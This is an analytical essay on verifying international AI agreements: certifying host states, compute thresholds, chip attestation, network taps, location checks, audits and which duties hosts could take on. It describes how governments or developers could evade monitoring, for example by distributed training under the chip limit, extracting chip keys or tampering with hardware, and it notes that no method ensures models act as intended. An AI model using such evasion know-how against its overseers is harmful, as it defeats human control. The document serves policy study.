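*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each national regulator would deal with the companies on its own territory, and the organization would check whether the country met agreed minimum standards of oversight. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to them. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

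The proposal's cleverest feature is that it makes punishment the default. Members would write the trade bans into their own laws, and the organization could refuse to certify a country that did not. The bans would then apply to any country that lost its certificate unless governments acted together to prevent it. If Saudi Arabia lost its certificate, for example, British officials would not have to decide whether the case was worth a quarrel.

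Trager and colleagues also see keeping international inspectors away from AI companies as an advantage over the IAEA's model, because governments with leading developers worry about losing secrets. National regulators could also respond faster to violations. A country without enough specialists could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, which would help a host that is willing to enforce the rules but unable to.

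The scheme does less for *d*. An organization that certifies governments would see mainly laws, budgets and procedures, and audits of aviation authorities have shown that these guarantee little about daily work. A host could pass because its inspectorate was excellent overall, even if inspectors never visited its largest investor. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a gearbox with the help of an uncertified model. The ban on chip exports is more practical. It would probably work best against medium-sized hosts that depend on foreign chips, such as Malaysia, since few governments would risk banning imports from the United States or China.

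### Rivals that check each other

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies much less on trust in hosts. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility.

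At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

A hundred such clusters working together could do it in 18 days if distance didn't slow them down. In practice it would slow them somewhat, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The 16-chip limit therefore makes cheating slow and awkward, but not impossible.

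Host states would help find the chips through their police and mandatory reporting. But the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Using two rival verifiers reduces the risk of capture, because an official who wanted to protect a cheat would have to deceive both. Brazil and Argentina rely on a similar rivalry in their nuclear inspections.

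The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which one party demands a visit to a site it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish and may face an accusation in return. An inspection right that nobody uses adds little to *d*, although it may deter some cheating.

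Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the compute the draft would allow. Few governments will accept such a ban unless they share the institute's fear of extinction. Governments could still use the same verification methods for a milder rule with a higher threshold.

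### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, divides a verifier's task into checking declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the verifier must establish that the developer produced its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test. For undeclared uses, it must establish that known data centers have accounted for all their work and that there are no hidden data centers.

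Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification that could each contribute to outside checks on a host's enforcement of AI rules.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own work for confidential analysis | The verifier may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
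| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much compute the site used | Analysts also need a separate, trusted computer cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well |
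| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The layers are most useful if they fail independently. If each has only a 20% chance of exposing a violation, all six together have a chance of

1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74%

With *s* still at 0.5, the loss a host must fear would fall from ten times its gain to 2.7 times. In a real host state, however, several layers might fail together. A government determined to hide a training run could threaten potential whistleblowers and coach staff before their interviews, so the layers that depend on people might not provide three separate chances to detect it.

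Those three layers need no new technology, so governments could begin using them soon. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified in the other three layers, but they expect that cheats could get around those layers until engineers have done much more development and testing.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and describes the three as complementary. In the Riyadh case, oversight might mean an inspector who interviews the operator's staff, proof might be a cryptographic record that the developer ran a required test, and infrastructure might include a tamper-resistant meter in the building. Saudi officials could delay the inspector or interfere with the meter, but they could not easily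 forge the cryptographic record.

Shih and colleagues caution that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding practical, acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. The paper shows that researchers on both sides can at least agree on what to study, though it commits neither government to anything. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favors tamper-evident records that the developer does not hold alone.

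### What can monitoring devices do today?

A network tap on the cables between machines copies some of the traffic. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, so the traffic contains a lot of evidence about the work. A trusted computer checks whether the traffic matches the job the developer declared. Analog sensors, such as power meters, reveal less about each job but can help estimate how much computation the whole site performed.

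A verifier could combine these instruments with spot checks. The developer hands over a sealed list of its jobs, and the verifier reruns random parts of them on a trusted cluster to see whether they produce the declared results. The verifier then adds up the compute the genuine jobs needed and compares it with the sensors' total. If the sensors near Riyadh indicated 3.1 × 10^25 operations over 90 days and the declared jobs accounted for 2.8 × 10^25, the remaining 3 × 10^24 would be three times the limit in the draft treaty.

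Nuclear inspectors call a similar gap "material unaccounted for" and face the same difficulty. If the sensor estimate could be wrong by 10%, the gap might be only measurement error. At a site ten times as large, 10% would be more than 3 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide a training run three times the size of the European threshold.

With attestation, the chip itself provides evidence. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then uses the key to sign a report of what it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the technology is not ready for the hundreds or thousands of linked chips in a frontier training run.

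Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers in 5 milliseconds must be within 750 km of the server. A chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Riyadh, because a signal from a server in Riyadh would need at least 40 milliseconds to get there and back. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device, and it doesn't reveal whether a customer in Shanghai is using the chip remotely.

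*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 such mechanisms. Regulators can already use billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections. Chip registries and location checks need more engineering but no new science. Compute meters inside the chip, proofs of how a developer trained a model and built-in off-switches still need substantial research, although an international treaty would rely on them most. Chip companies might take 18 months to four years to develop such features, and enough of the new chips could take another four years to come into use. Work that began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. The paper estimates that the few companies now able to make advanced chips could lose their dominance between about 2032 and 2036, after which it would be much harder to put a feature in every chip.

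Even if the devices can be broken, they are good enough against a company if they make cheating more expensive than compliance. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, and the work would leave marks. A verifier should worry more about a secret weakness added to the design before manufacturing.

AAL-4, the strictest of four audit levels in a scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues, includes looking for such marks. It involves short-notice inspections, attestation, continuous monitoring meant to detect deliberate deception, and destructive tests of sample hardware. If a host had altered 5% of the chips at a site, an auditor would need to cut open about 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum next to the $300 million cluster near Riyadh.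 But Brundage and colleagues do not think audits at the highest levels are technically or organizationally feasible yet.

Inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that they could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry a model's answers but not the updates that a large training run requires. An inspector could check these links without seeing the customer's code.

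### Are chips enough like plutonium?

Proposals to delegate AI oversight are often modeled on the IAEA. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Each one is a separate object, so a count has none of the measurement error that occurs at a large plutonium plant. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a registry could track each one from the factory to the scrapyard. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border or an exit would not pick them up.

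Inspectors can count chips accurately and still know little about how anyone uses them. A nuclear inspector who finds a sealed can of plutonium intact knows that nobody has made a bomb from it, but a developer could train a forbidden model on 10,000 chips that stay under a camera all year. An enrichment plant is a closer comparison because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspectors sample the uranium to check which one the plant is making. A data center's output is harder to sample because it is data, which the developer may have encrypted and will not want to share.

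Stolen data can also be copied. A model with a trillion weights might take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. If nuclear inspectors discover a theft after three weeks, the plutonium may still be recoverable before it becomes a weapon, but a regulator that discovers a stolen model that late can't know how many copies exist. The file's size helps somewhat, because an unexpected transfer of a terabyte is easier to notice than a stolen password.

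The comparison with nuclear safeguards holds fairly well where the host is the developer, or close to it. Where a government owns the nuclear plants, the IAEA still makes its own measurements. A regulator that relied on Emirati officials to check G42 would also need to make its own measurements.

AI inspections, like nuclear inspections, can expose military and commercial secrets. In AI, the secrets are harder to keep out of the inspection. Factory operators under managed access can cover their machines, but the model weights an AI inspector wants to test are what a competitor or spy would want to steal. Running the test inside a sealed area of the chip could solve this, if the technology becomes good enough.

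Compute thresholds also go out of date faster than plutonium thresholds. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed enough since 1945 to make the IAEA's 8 kg threshold useless, but the compute needed for a given ability falls every year, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models illustrated. Any agreement that specifies a number of operations will therefore need to give someone the authority to lower it.

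### Would verification give away too much?

Defenders of verification have become fairly confident that it is technically feasible. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology. It estimates that with a serious effort, they could check compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years.

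Baker and colleagues also argue that the United States restricts chip sales to whole countries partly because it can't see what buyers do with the chips. If it could, it might sell more to customers with harmless uses. A host that admitted inspectors could then gain chips by enforcing the rules strictly, which would offset some of what it might earn from leniency.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that outside checks could make a host's enforcement credible. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

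Daley expects the same conflict over AI, but worse, because its parts reinforce each other. Access that reassures one side exposes the other's secrets, while limits on access leave doubts that domestic opponents use to demand more access. Better AI tools help inspectors detect violations but also let them infer more secrets from the same data. Verification also cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and a country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring.

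Daley's argument is about the United States and China, and it applies less to a host such as Saudi Arabia. The secrets in the data center near Riyadh belong mainly to the Canadian developer and the American operator, so the Saudi government loses less by admitting a foreign inspector and may gain chips. The developer could still object, and the US government could too if the inspector came from a rival country. Daley notes that even an American-Chinese agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

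Much therefore depends on how much a verifier needs to see. Counting chips reveals little that a competitor could use, and the defenders are probably right that it could begin soon. Checking a limit on a model's capabilities would require access to the model, and in that case Daley's objection is hard to answer with present technology. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo suggests agreeing on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check while the developer withholds its weights and data. The firm builds monitoring devices and so stands to gain from the idea, but governments could try it in one data center and have experts look for leaks before relying on it.

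### Which duties could a host take on?

A regulator can trust a host with some duties and not others, because the duties differ in how much skill they take, how much a host gains by neglecting them, and how easily an outsider can discover the neglect.

| Duty | How far could a regulator trust the host? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A long way | Random recounts and the manufacturer's sales records |
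| Identifying customers | For most customers, but not the largest | Test customers with false identities |
| Guarding sites | A long way against thieves, less against the host's own agencies | Tamper-evident seals, staff interviews and security tests |
| Judging model safety | Hardly at all | The regulator or a specialist institute does the work |
| Ordering a halt | To carry out the order, but not to decide | Timed drills |

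Chip counting is the strongest case for delegating to hosts, because a false count can conflict with someone else's records. If Malaysia reported 100,000 chips and Nvidia's records showed 110,000 delivered there, Malaysia or Nvidia would have to explain the difference. The comparison would also help reveal a data center missing from the host's list.

Host states can supervise how operators identify their customers, and outsiders can test whether the identification works. Researchers posed as customers to test firms that sell shell companies, and a regulator could do the same by asking operators for 1,000 chips in the name of a company with hidden owners. This works less well for the biggest developers because nobody can easily pretend to be one, but there are few of them, so the regulator could examine their ownership itself.

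The host is well suited to guarding a site because it has the police and usually wants to keep thieves out. But its intelligence service may want a copy of the model. A regulator worried about that should insist that the developer hold the encryption keys outside the country, which would protect stored copies but not necessarily a model in use.

Few hosts could judge whether a model is safe, and even the best-equipped institutes struggle to do so. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that they knew of no method that ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Certification by a host's ministry would therefore add little assurance. The regulator should keep the duty of judging safety or share it with other countries' institutes, and ask the host only to confirm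 that the model in its territory is the one the experts tested.

The regulator, or a group of governments, should decide whether to halt a customer's computing job, because the host would lose business by stopping a large customer and might be tempted to stop a company it disliked for unrelated reasons. The host and operator can then carry out the order faster than anyone else could. A regulator could test them by ordering an unannounced halt to a harmless job and timing the response.

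Governments can sometimes bypass the host. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users had lost access to two Anthropic models in June because of an American export control decision, and that Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. The United States could act through the developer because Anthropic is an American company. Britain would not have that power over the Canadian developer, and a developer that was trying to hide a model would be less likely to comply.

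An off-switch built into the chips would bypass both the host and the developer. In one design, each chip has thousands of small circuits that need their electronic licenses renewed periodically, or the chip stops working. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Nobody has built such a chip. Many states would also object to letting a foreign government turn off their data centers, a power the IAEA does not have over nuclear plants. Requiring a majority of several governments to agree might partly answer this objection, but it would slow an urgent halt.

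### Where governments stand

Several host states have endorsed outside checks in principle. The UAE, Bahrain, Singapore and Ireland all signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21. It asks for mandatory testing before companies release models, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. Signing required little of these host states, because the statement neither commits them to admit inspectors nor mentions data centers.

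Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by the next day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not. That week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). An institution without American support could still collect incident reports and train inspectors, but it would have little control over the supply of chips, which is what hosts most fear losing. The UN's scientific advisers had concluded in 2025 that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025).

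Washington has been more open to talking with Beijing directly. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI at their May 2026 summit, although only Beijing initially announced it as a formal outcome, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. IFP, the think tank that estimated China's remote access to chips, wants the two governments to use it to prepare verification measures. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. The only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

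Britain hopes to bring the various efforts together when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact": humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and quickly report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help hosts that can't judge models themselves. But the published aims concern developers and give no role to host states or data center operators.

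Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Until Parliament passes one, a British official who called Riyadh about an unreported training run would have no British reporting rule to enforce.
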